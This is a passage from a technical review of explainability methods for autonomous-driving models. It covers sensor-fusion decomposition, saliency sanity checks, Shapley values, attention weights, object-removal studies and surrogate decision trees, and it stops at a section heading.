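Many perception networks fuse camera images with radar or LiDAR data, so a heat map on the camera image covers only part of their input. In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) divide a fusion network's output into a part for each sensor and a remainder they call the bias.

Their method runs the network twice. In the first run, with all sensors on, it stores the ratio of output to input at every activation unit. For a ReLU unit, which passes positive values and blocks negative ones, the ratio is 1 or 0. In the second run, each unit multiplies its input by the stored ratio. The method treats the normalization layers in a similar way. Together these changes make the network linear, so the camera part, the radar part and the bias add up exactly to the original output. In one scene, the radar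 part contained a vehicle that was uncertain in the camera part.

To test the separation, Park and colleagues replaced the radar data with data from an unrelated scene. The correlation between the new and original parts was only 0.05 for radar and 1.00 for the camera. When they replaced the camera images instead, the correlation was 0.15 for the camera part and 1.00 for the radar part. With SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among its inputs, the correlation for the unchanged sensor was only about 0.7.

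The perfect 1.00 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the ratios stay frozen from the original scene and new radar data cannot reach the camera part. Freezing the ratios also misses some kinds of influence. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 1 from the camera and −2 from the radar. The total is −1, so the unit outputs 0, the stored ratio is 0, and both sensors get a contribution of 0. Without the radar the unit would have output 1, so the radar suppressed the signal, but the decomposition does not show this. Park and colleagues acknowledge two other gaps. The bias part can detect some vehicles by itself, so those detections are attributed to neither sensor. Attention layers also multiply camera values by radar values, which produces terms that belong to neither sensor alone.

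Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, study when each sensor fails, without examining the inside of the fusion network. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same scenes and recorded which detectors found each of about 400,000 labelled objects. On nuScenes, 16.8% of traffic cones were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Objects that only the camera detector found were most common at 10 to 30 metres, a range where designers usually consider LiDAR stronger.

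Cao and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which detectors would find an object from properties such as its distance, category and number of laser points, and computed Shapley values for the classifier within each distance zone. The number of points mattered most within 10 metres, category from 10 to 30, volume from 30 to 50, and distance beyond that. Distance ranked second when all zones were combined, but only fourth within 10 metres. These scores explain the classifier, not the detectors, and the classifier is weakest on objects found only by the camera. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.45 for those objects and at least 0.74 for the other outcomes.

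### Scrambling the network

A heat map can look right merely because it traces outlines. Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained network. They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each step. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining anything the network learned. In the second, they compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

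Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together to get finer detail. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost immediately. Grad-CAM's pass was not clear-cut either, because its maps for a large image classifier stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation when compared by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look.

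Later work often cites these results as if they applied to all heat maps. In *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) name Grad-CAM among the methods added to driving systems, then cite the 2018 study as evidence against such maps without mentioning that Grad-CAM passed its tests. They also repeat, without testing it, a claim that Grad-CAM highlights road edges a driving policy never used.

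Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that some of the failures may come from the test images rather than the methods. In a picture of one bird on a plain background, a map has little else to mark, whether or not the network has learned anything. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, guided backpropagation passes a revised test that uses images with several objects or parts of objects.

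Padmanabhan and colleagues applied the randomization test to three object detectors, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each. They scored by eye how much the maps changed, using criteria such as texture and whether the map still highlighted only the object. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods, and SSD scored 5 with all four. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with both versions of integrated gradients but only 1 with both versions of guided backpropagation, for which the randomized network produced a checkerboard pattern.

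They conclude that success depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. For example, they observe that guided backpropagation filters gradients at ReLU units, but EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method reduces to plain gradients, which had already passed in 2018. An engineer therefore can't assume that a method that passes on one detector will pass on another. The evidence is thin, however, because the study used only 15 images of everyday scenes and did not include Grad-CAM. It is also inconsistent about Faster R-CNN, which fails according to the captions, although every method is reported as passing in the text.

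Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the trained weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Masks unlike the training data

Suppose an engineer paints a black square over the red lamp of a traffic light and the network's score for "red light" drops. The network may have lost its evidence, or it may be reacting to the square. Its training images contained hardly any perfectly black squares, so it never learned a sensible output for such a picture. A black patch in the traffic light's housing also looks like a lamp that is switched off. Blurring the lamp instead makes it look like a lamp in fog. Inpainting, which fills the gap with generated scenery, looks more natural, but the score then depends on what the generator put there.

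Schinagl and colleagues defend their deletions as realistic because one object often hides part of another in real scans, but the resemblance is only partial. A real obstacle returns laser points of its own and hides everything behind it, whereas their method deletes the points in scattered cubes and puts nothing in front. A more serious problem is that PointPillars sometimes detected an object in a box that contained no points. According to the maps, these detections came from distinctive gaps in the points on the ground. If gaps count as evidence for the detector, deleting ground points can add evidence for a car as well as remove it.

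Integrated gradients doesn't use masks, but it still relies on unnatural inputs. Its path runs through images at partial brightness or, in the method of You and colleagues, through cars whose points are bunched towards one corner. The same problem arises with tables of features. Cao and colleagues point out that a standard Shapley calculation for a pedestrian 45 metres away would substitute point counts from nearby trucks, which have hundreds of points, far more than a pedestrian at that distance could have. They therefore draw substitute values only from objects in the same distance zone.

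### Finding faults with imperfect maps

In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note that a strange heat map may come from a faulty model or a faulty explanation, and that a viewer can't tell which from the picture.

The best argument for heat maps is that, even so, they give engineers leads to follow up, and a lead can be wrong fairly often and still save time. In human studies summarized in the short *Grad-CAM* paper (2016), untrained people could pick out the stronger of two networks from their maps even when both had made the same predictions. Schinagl and colleagues used their maps to examine two false alarms by PointPillars. It had mistaken a dumpster for a car, apparently because the top rear edge resembled roof rails, and a trailer for a car, apparently because of the licence plate. Both explanations are specific enough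 to test, for instance by deleting the plate's points or by adding trailers with plates to the training data.

Kuznietsov and colleagues write that explanations help developers inspect and debug models, which can make the models more robust. Finding out whether a particular set of scores led to a better detector requires comparing versions of the detector built with and without those scores.

Cao and colleagues made such comparisons, but scored the importance of object properties, not pixels. They built a map that estimates how reliably the camera and the LiDAR detect objects in each cell of an overhead grid. The scores had shown that different factors mattered at different distances, so they fitted a separate model for each distance zone. They then added the map to four existing fusion detectors and retrained only the fusion stage. Mean average precision, a standard detection score out of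 100, rose by 1.3 points for TransFusion, 1.1 for BEVFusion and 0.4 for FUTR3D. GAFusion, whose fusion already adapts to the scene, gained 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

For BEVFusion, the full version of the map, with separate distance zones, gained 1.1 points. The same retraining without the map gained only 0.3, and a map of random values lowered the score by 0.2, so most of the improvement came from the map's content. Much of that content did not depend on importance scores, since the reliability estimates come from records of what each detector found. A map based on position and point density gained 0.6 points, and the half-point difference between it and the full version is the part of the gain most plausibly due to the importance scores.

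## Importance methods for prediction, planning and end-to-end driving

A planner often receives a short list of facts, such as the distance to a van and the colour of a traffic light, whereas a detector receives pixels. The planner outputs a manoeuvre, a path or a probability of braking, and an importance method assigns each fact a share of that output. End-to-end models also take pixels as input, so some methods first group the pixels into objects and then score each object by its effect on the path.

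### Dividing up a braking probability

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a driving model, the players are the input features and the winnings are the output. Let F be the set of all M features, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

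where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i becomes known. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The value is therefore the average change that a feature makes, over every order in which someone could reveal the features.

Suppose a planner outputs a braking probability of 0.1 given neither the gap to the van nor the state of the light, 0.5 given only that the gap is short, 0.4 given only that the light is red, and 0.9 given both. If the gap comes first, it raises the probability by 0.4, and the light then raises it by another 0.4. If the light comes first, it raises the probability by 0.3, and the gap then raises it by 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives the gap a value of (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45 and the light a value of (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35. These sum to 0.8,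 the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

Averaging over orders also gives credit to redundant evidence. For the imaginary network that brakes for either the light or the van, removing one cause at a time gives both a score of 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever cause comes first raises the output from 0 (driving on) to 1 (braking) and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5.

Shapley values are attractive because they are the only scores with three properties, which *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) sets out. Local accuracy means that the scores and a base value add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more in every combination, its score doesn't fall. Computing the scores requires the numbers v(S), and the three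 properties don't determine how to obtain them.

### What "not known" means

A neural network needs a number in every input slot, so an engineer who wants to withhold the gap has to replace it with another value. One choice is a fixed baseline, such as 50 metres. Another is to try many gaps from the recorded data, whatever colour the light was in those recordings, and average the outputs. A third is to use only gaps from recordings in which the light was also red.

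The last two choices give the same answer if gap and light are unrelated, but they are related because lead cars stop at red lights. Suppose a network ignores the light and outputs a braking probability of 0.9 when the gap is short and 0.1 otherwise. The light is red in half of the recordings, and the gap is short in 80% of the red-light recordings and 20% of the others. The average output is 0.5 when neither feature is known. The car then meets a red light and a short gap, and the output is 0.9.

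If the engineer draws gaps from all the recordings, knowing that the light is red leaves the average at 0.5, so the light scores 0 and the gap scores 0.4. If the engineer draws gaps only from red-light recordings, knowing that the light is red raises the average to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the light scores (0.24 + 0)/2 = 0.12 and the gap scores (0.4 + 0.16)/2 = 0.28. Both sets of scores add up to 0.4 and satisfy the formula.

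Anyone checking this network for causal confusion needs the first answer, because the second assigns importance to a light that the network ignores. The second answer is useful for learning how well the light predicts the car's braking. But getting the first answer requires running the network on combinations of inputs that hardly occur on the road, the same difficulty that Cao and colleagues had with pedestrians and truck-sized point counts.

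SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's widely used method for estimating Shapley values, does not remove the ambiguity. *Perceived risk evolution* describes it as the change in the expected prediction when conditioning on a feature, which corresponds to drawing from red-light recordings only. The common sampling version treats the features as independent and draws from all recordings. A paper that gives the first definition but uses the sampling version may therefore compute a different quantity from the one it defines.

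### Estimating the sum

The formula needs the model's output for every combination of features. Six features have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, which is easy, but 30 features have more than a billion. SHAP uses a simpler model to stand in for the full one, which *Probabilistic Prediction of Longitudinal Trajectory Considering Driving Heterogeneity with Interpretability* (2023) writes in essence as

f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢxᵢ′

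Here xᵢ′ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 otherwise, and φ₀ is the output when no features are known, 0.1 in the braking example. The program runs the driving model on randomly chosen combinations of known features and fits the φ values to the outputs by weighted least squares. Combinations in which almost all or almost none of the features are known get the most weight, because they best isolate the effect of single features. With the correct weights, the fitted values approach the Shapley values as the number of runs grows. For some kinds of model, such as decision trees, faster methods use the model's structure.

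### Merges and lane changes

SHAP suits lane-change models because their inputs are usually a few distances and speeds. *On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers* (2022) applied it to merging from a slip road, where drivers have to change lanes. The model had six input features, few enough to compute the Shapley sum exactly. The study calculated SHAP values for 796 recorded merges at set moments in the decision, which gives a distribution of scores for each feature at each moment. The scores describe a model of human drivers, which may weigh the features differently from the drivers even if it predicts their behaviour well.

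*Probabilistic Prediction of Longitudinal Trajectory* used SHAP on a recurrent network that forecasts a vehicle's motion along its lane. One aim was to test whether indicators of each driver's habits contribute to accurate forecasts. SHAP can't establish this alone, because it divides each prediction among the input features whether or not the prediction is right. A feature that pushes every forecast the wrong way would also get a high score. Measuring the indicators' contribution to accuracy would require comparing the errors of networks trained with and without them.

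Other lane-change studies do not use Shapley values. *Explainable Online Lane Change Predictions on a Digital Twin* (2022) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the predicted class's score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed. One backward pass gives scores for all the inputs, so the method is fast enough to run alongside the predictor.

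*From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) replaces the list of scores with a chain of causes. Its predictor contains a graph of variables, and the explanation works backwards through this graph from the predicted manoeuvre. It keeps the parent variables whose observed values support the prediction when the program intervenes on them, then repeats the step for their own parents. In one example, the predictor switched from "lane keeping" to "right lane change" 4.52 seconds before the vehicle crossed the marking, and shortly afterwards reached 84% confidence. At that moment the vehicle showed strong rightward acceleration and what the study calls a "cautious following TTC" (time to collision). A chain is more informative than two separate scores, but its quality depends on the graph. Rightward acceleration also means that the vehicle has already begun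 to change lanes, so it does little to explain why the driver decided to.

### What an attention weight measures

Many planners and end-to-end models contain attention layers, which produce a set of weights at no extra cost. In a planner that stores each road user as a vector, an attention layer gives object i a score sᵢ, turns the scores into weights and mixes the objects' vectors vᵢ in those proportions:

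αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  output = Σ αᵢvᵢ

The weights are positive and sum to 1, but they aren't shares of responsibility for the output, because the output also depends on the vectors they multiply. Suppose each vector is a single number that counts towards braking, 0.1 for the van and 2 for the light, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The output is 0.07 + 0.6 = 0.67, so the light contributes about nine tenths of it despite a weight of only 0.3. If the van is deleted, the light's weight rises to 1 and the output rises to 2, which means the van's presence lowered the braking signal.

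Real planners stack several such layers. After the first, the van's vector already contains information about the light, so a large weight on the van in the last layer may reflect either the van or the light. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) nevertheless classifies built-in attention as an intrinsic explanation and heat maps computed afterwards as post-hoc. The same division causes problems in the tables of Kuznietsov and colleagues.

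### Kim and Canny's filter

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from a single front camera on about 16 hours of driving from three datasets. Convolutional layers turned each image into a grid of 10 × 20 locations, and an attention layer gave each location a weight. A recurrent network then predicted how sharply to turn. Adding attention did not make the steering less accurate. On the Comma.ai dataset, for example, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 degrees for an earlier design without it.

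They then tested the attention maps by masking parts of the image. Their program scattered 500 points over the image, more densely where attention was high, and grouped nearby points into clusters. For each cluster, it drew an outline, set the pixels inside to zero and ran the network again. If the prediction got worse, the program kept the region on the map; otherwise it deleted the region. It found that 62% of the attended regions were spurious on the Comma.ai data and 58% on a set of motorway recordings from Hyundai.

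Kim and Canny give a plausible explanation of why an attention layer highlights regions that turn out not to matter. The layer has to pass on everything that might matter, and a later part of the network decides what does, so the layer will highlight roadside bushes where a sign could have been. Their filter uses black patches, which have the same problems as any mask. It would also wrongly reject a region that influenced the steering by misleading the network, because hiding that region makes the steering more accurate.

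Three years later *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) tried ordinary attention in ChauffeurNet, an imitation-trained driving network, and called the resulting maps "vague and verbose".

### Attention-based explanations in 2025 and 2026

Papers on recent driving models still present attention, or a similar mechanism, as evidence of interpretability. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) adds a training penalty to TCP, an existing camera-based model, so that its internal feature maps respond to different parts of the image. The paper compares this effect to attention. In a simulator, the driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100, and maps of the active regions covered about 30% of the area of pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights, up from less than 10%.

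The evidence that these regions determine the driving is much weaker. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn report correlations of 0.122 and 0.186 between the amount of highlighting and the two steering signals that the model combines. Squared, these mean that the highlighting accounts for 1.5% and 3.5% of the variation in steering. For the first signal, the original model's correlation was stronger, at −0.223. They interpret the change from negative to positive as better focus and state that the explained variance tripled, but their table gives a ratio of 0.30, which is a 70% fall. They did not test whether removing the highlighted regions changed the steering. The new penalty may have improved the driving and made the maps tidier without either change causing the other.

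Some models described as attention-based are explained with other methods. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a network with an attention module that chooses among four actions, such as "stop" and "turn left", and 21 stock reasons, such as "traffic light is green". The heat maps come from Grad-CAM, applied to an equal mix of the action scores and the reason scores, so a bright region may have affected only the choice of reason. The network scored 48.7% on getting the action and reason right together, against 46.2% for an earlier model. Human annotators chose the reasons that count as correct, so the score measures how plausible the network's reasons are.

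*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) warns that attention may not be faithful in modern planners with many components, where the internal weights can stop corresponding to locations in the image. It divides images from several cameras into patches and scores sets of patches by their effect on the planned trajectory.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) ran the most direct test in *Attention Is Not Relevance*. They used PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects and outputs a speed and a path, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. In each scene they deleted one object at a time and measured how much the plan changed. Reordering the list can also change the plan, so they first measured that effect and set thresholds of 2.0 metres per second for speed and 1.5 metres for the path, which 99% of reorderings stay below. They counted an object as relevant if deleting it changed the plan by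 more than either threshold.

PlanT has eight layers, each with eight sets of attention weights. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried three ways of combining these: using only the last layer, adding up all the weights, and multiplying the layers together to follow information through the network. They ranked the objects by the result and classified everything above the first sharp drop as relevant. Using only the last layer gave the worst results throughout. Multiplying gave fewer false alarms than adding but missed more relevant objects. The table shows the results for adding. Recall is the share of relevant objects that were selected, and precision is the share of selected objects that were relevant. Each column uses the cut-off that gives the best result for that measure, so no single setting achieves both.

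| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

When two objects are relevant, attention typically highlights only one. This tends to be the vehicle directly ahead, possibly because PlanT learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed by that vehicle. On a single-lane road, if any object is relevant, it is nearly always the vehicle ahead. In one example at a junction, however, attention highlighted a car that was already leaving but not one that was crossing the planned path.

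The low precision somewhat overstates the case against attention. An object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second counts as irrelevant under these thresholds, and deleting one object at a time hides the influence of objects that duplicate each other. Neither point explains the low recall, because the objects that attention missed did change the plan by more than the thresholds. Earlier support for attention in PlanT was less direct. A rule-based driver received only the object with the most attention and was tested on whether it avoided collisions. This shows that the object mattered for avoiding collisions, but not that PlanT's own plan depended on it.

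### Deleting road users from recorded traffic

Removal can also test whether a model responds to things it should ignore. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to watch 20-second recordings from Waymo's vehicles and mark every road user that affected the vehicle's driving. A road user counted as causal if any of the recording's five labellers marked it. On average, only 13% of road users counted as causal. Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the non-causal road users and ran models that predict the vehicle's path. They measured the distance between the real path and the closest of six predictions.

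If the models relied on what mattered to a human driver, little should have changed, but the error changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres per example, or 25% to 38% of the original error. The error went down in many examples, so a simple average would have hidden much of the effect by letting increases and decreases cancel out. The error barely changed in most examples, but it changed by more than a metre in a few. In one example, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the vehicle made.

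Deleting seven eighths of the traffic leaves unusually empty streets, which may explain part of the change. One of the models, MultiPath++, was less sensitive when Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones. Their benchmark does not score the importance of individual road users. They objected to scores based on single deletions because two pedestrians may block the same path, so removing either one alone makes no difference.

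### Shapley values for objects in an image

Goldshmidt (2025) introduced PixelSHAP in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*. The method can in principle handle the two pedestrians. It treats each object in an image as a player. One program outlines the objects, and another hides chosen combinations of them and queries a vision-language model with the same question about each version. The value v(S) is the similarity between the new answer and the original, which a separate language network computes from numerical summaries of the two texts.

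To save time, PixelSHAP first hides each object alone. Goldshmidt cites earlier work on text prompts, where scores from this step had a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. The step would still miss both pedestrians, so the method then samples larger combinations of objects to hide. Hiding an object along its outline leaves a recognizable silhouette, and a rectangle can cover its neighbours, so Goldshmidt uses a rectangle but leaves the neighbouring objects visible.

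For each everyday photograph in the tests, GPT-4o wrote a question and named the object needed to answer it. PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 60.6% of cases when explaining GPT-4o and 67.5% when explaining Gemini 2.0 Flash. Always picking the most central object succeeded in 37.5% of cases. PixelSHAP is scored on whether it finds the object that should matter, so if a model based its answer on the background, a faithful explanation would be scored as wrong.

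Text is also the wrong output to measure for a driving model, because the text may still read "Slow down for the pedestrian" when the planned path has moved half a metre closer to the kerb.

### Erasing objects from Alpamayo's view

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erase one object at a time from a camera image and measure how far the trajectory from Alpamayo 1 shifts. They call this method Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. They used 210 front-camera frames from nuScenes, choosing the frame with the most objects from each scene. A detector found the objects, a segmentation program outlined them, and an image generator replaced each one with plausible background, producing 3,062 edited images.

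Alpamayo builds its trajectory from random noise, so the same image can give different paths. Panda and colleagues therefore drew several trajectories for each image and averaged them point by point. The average deviation is the mean distance between the averaged paths for the original and edited images:

AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

where T is the number of points on the path. The final deviation is the distance between the two end points. They repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds.

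Erasing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a truck 0.51, a traffic light 0.48, a person 0.46 and a car 0.35. Traffic lights had a large effect even though they take up few pixels. In general, larger objects had more effect, and the top-ranked object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, nearly three times as many as the second-ranked. Part of this may come from the editing, since the generator has to fill in more of the scene when a larger object is erased.

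Red lights had a much greater effect than green ones, with an average deviation of 0.758 metres against 0.229 and a final deviation of 2.241 metres against 0.672. We would hope for this difference in a model that uses the signal's colour, but the program that sorted the lights by colour could classify only 119 of the 531. Cars at red lights also differ from cars at green ones in other ways, and Panda and colleagues point to the difference between a stationary and a moving car. Changing the lamp from red to green in the same image would separate the effect of the colour from that of the situation.

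The rankings of individual objects are unstable. Only 39.7% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there across the three seeds, and 5.7% of all objects kept their exact rank. (The running text gives 14.6% for staying in the top three, but the table lists that figure as the share of top-three objects that kept their exact rank.) In a scene with 15 objects, about the average, a random ranking would keep a top-three object in the top three for both other seeds only 4% of the time, so the scores carry some information. But an investigator who ran the method once could easily blame the wrong object.

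This instability also affects the odder findings. In one scene a tennis racket ranked first, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path. Panda and colleagues suggest that Alpamayo responds to the scene as a whole, with several cues pointing to the same action. They also report that 49.3% of removals brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's path. Random disturbance would also do this about half the time, so the result is no evidence for a holistic model over noise. It would help to measure a noise floor, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did, for instance by comparing the trajectories from two seeds on the unedited image.

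### Following a removal through the layers

In the second half of the study, Panda and colleagues looked for the point inside Alpamayo where a removal changes the model's internal vectors. The model has a vision encoder with 27 blocks, a language model with 36 layers and the action expert, which produces the trajectory. At each layer, they measured one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors for the original and edited images, which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge.

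In the vision encoder, the differences at the erased object's position were negative and around 10⁻⁷. Panda and colleagues conclude that the edited region is more "self-consistent" than the original. But the measure cannot be negative, because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and 10⁻⁷ is about the size of a rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. If the figures are correct, the encoder produced the same vectors with and without a bus at that spot, but an error in the comparison seems more likely.

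In the language model, the curves stayed flat up to layer 15 and then separated. By layer 35 the difference was about 0.06 for buses, 0.02 for trucks and still near zero for cars. At the last position in the sequence, which summarizes the scene before the action expert starts, the difference peaked between layers 20 and 25 and then shrank to a median of 0.0002. Panda and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into word probabilities as though it came from the final layer. Erasing an object changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001, and for buses the probability sometimes rose. They infer that the model doesn't store objects as words at any layer.

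They then grouped the removals by whether the difference at the last position and the change in trajectory accuracy were each above or below their medians.

- In 33.0% of cases both were large ("coupled").
- In 33.1% both were small ("transparent").
- In 16.9% the internal difference was large but the accuracy hardly changed ("decoupled").
- In 16.9% the accuracy changed although the internal difference was small ("silent").

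If the two measures were unrelated, each group would hold 25%, so the internal difference does have some relation to the outcome. The silent group is harder to explain. Panda and colleagues interpret it as a sign of influence that bypasses the last position. Such influence has a simple route in Alpamayo, because the action expert also reads the stored values for the images. Noise could also explain the group, because the accuracy measure uses only the best of the sampled trajectories. Panda and colleagues had rejected such measures earlier in the paper for confusing sampling noise with causal influence.

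They also describe the action expert as an amplifier that enlarges the differences it receives by a factor of 115 to 180 on average. The factor exceeds 1,000 in scenes where the difference at the last position is about 0.0001, but dividing by a number that small produces a large ratio whatever the expert does.

In both halves of the study, Panda and colleagues set the inputs from every camera except the front one to zero and supplied a single still image, whereas Alpamayo normally receives several views. This limits the findings because a model without its side cameras may rely on the front image in ways that it would not on the road. The preprint is also unfinished in places. For example, the sentence on the deviation for buses still reads "X, Y m", although an appendix gives the values. The contrast between red and green lights and the greater effect of large vehicles are worth retesting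 with all the cameras running.

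## Surrogate models and counterfactual explanations

Erasing a bus from Alpamayo's view can show that the bus affected one planned path, but not how the model would treat a bus further away. An engineer who wants a rule for many scenes can fit a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the driving model. The engineer first chooses a set of states, which are moments described by inputs such as speed, gap and light colour, then runs the driving model on each state and records its outputs. Next, the engineer trains the surrogate, which could be a short decision tree, to reproduce those outputs. Finally, the engineer measures fidelity, which is how closely the two models agree on states held back from training. Because the surrogate is trained on the driving model's outputs instead of correct answers, a good surrogate will run red lights if the driving model does.

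### A linear fit around one decision

A surrogate can cover a single decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a linear model to the black box's behaviour near one input. For an image, a program first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME makes many copies of the image x, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the black box f on every copy z. It then fits a linear model g, which gives each patch a weight, by minimizing

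Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²,  where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches the copy kept, and D(x, z) is the copy's distance from the original. The factor π(z) makes copies that resemble the original count for more, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows only a fixed number of patches to have nonzero weights.

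The choice of σ can change the scores. The imaginary network that brakes for either the light or the van outputs 0 if both are hidden and 1 otherwise. Suppose the linear model is a constant plus one weight for each object. If all four versions of the scene count equally in the fit, the light and the van each get 0.5, the same as their Shapley values. If the original counts 1, the versions with one object hidden count 0.5 each, and the version with both hidden counts 0.1, the best fit gives each object only 0.2. It predicts 0.67 for the scene with both hidden, where the network outputs 0, because a sum of separate weights can't represent the rule that either object is enough to make the network brake.

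Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful if the black box is highly non-linear even near the input. They also note that patches cannot explain some behaviour, such as that of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". A driving model that slows down at dusk would present the same difficulty. They consider LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook. An investigator can check this by running LIME several times on the same frame and seeing whether it ranks the same patches highest.

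### Extracting a tree from a policy

An engineer can explain more than one decision by imitating the whole policy, the mapping from states to actions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, which turns a neural policy into a decision tree. The neural policies in the paper came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

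A tree trained only on states recorded from the network's own driving drives badly. Suppose it steers slightly wide in one bend. The car is now near the kerb, where the network never took it, so the tree has no example of how to recover and may drift further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that an imitator that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is 100 mistakes, one at every step, compared with an expected 1 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes.

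Their remedy, DAgger, lets the imitator drive and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the action it would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled states to the training data, trains a new imitator on all the data so far, and repeats the cycle. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a kart-racing game with a human expert. A controller trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps they added, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

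DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, even for a car driving near the edge of a cliff, as *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) objects. VIPER instead weights each state by how much the choice of action matters there. It uses the network's Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the network expects after taking action a in state s. The weight is

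w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of the action that the network would choose. Suppose that near a red light the network values braking at 100 and driving on at 20, and that on an open road its values for the best and worst actions are 100 and 98. The weights are 80 and 2, so VIPER draws the red-light state 40 times as often when it samples data for the next tree. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best in validation.

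In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. The Pong tree received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, rather than pixels, so the method suits a planner with a list of objects better than an end-to-end model with camera images. Harder tasks need much larger trees. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 9,757 nodes that earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. A program can check a tree of that size, but it is too large for a person to understand as an explanation. Some policies have no good tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the trees extracted from them perform poorly.

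VIPER aims to produce a tree that can replace the network. If the tree is only used to explain the network, the network keeps driving, so the tree's mistakes can't accumulate. But the tree misdescribes the network wherever the two disagree, even in states where the disagreement would be harmless, and VIPER's weights may leave many of these errors in the tree. The engineer should therefore also measure agreement on the states that the network reaches, and on any unusual states that the explanation has to cover.

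### When 95% agreement means nothing

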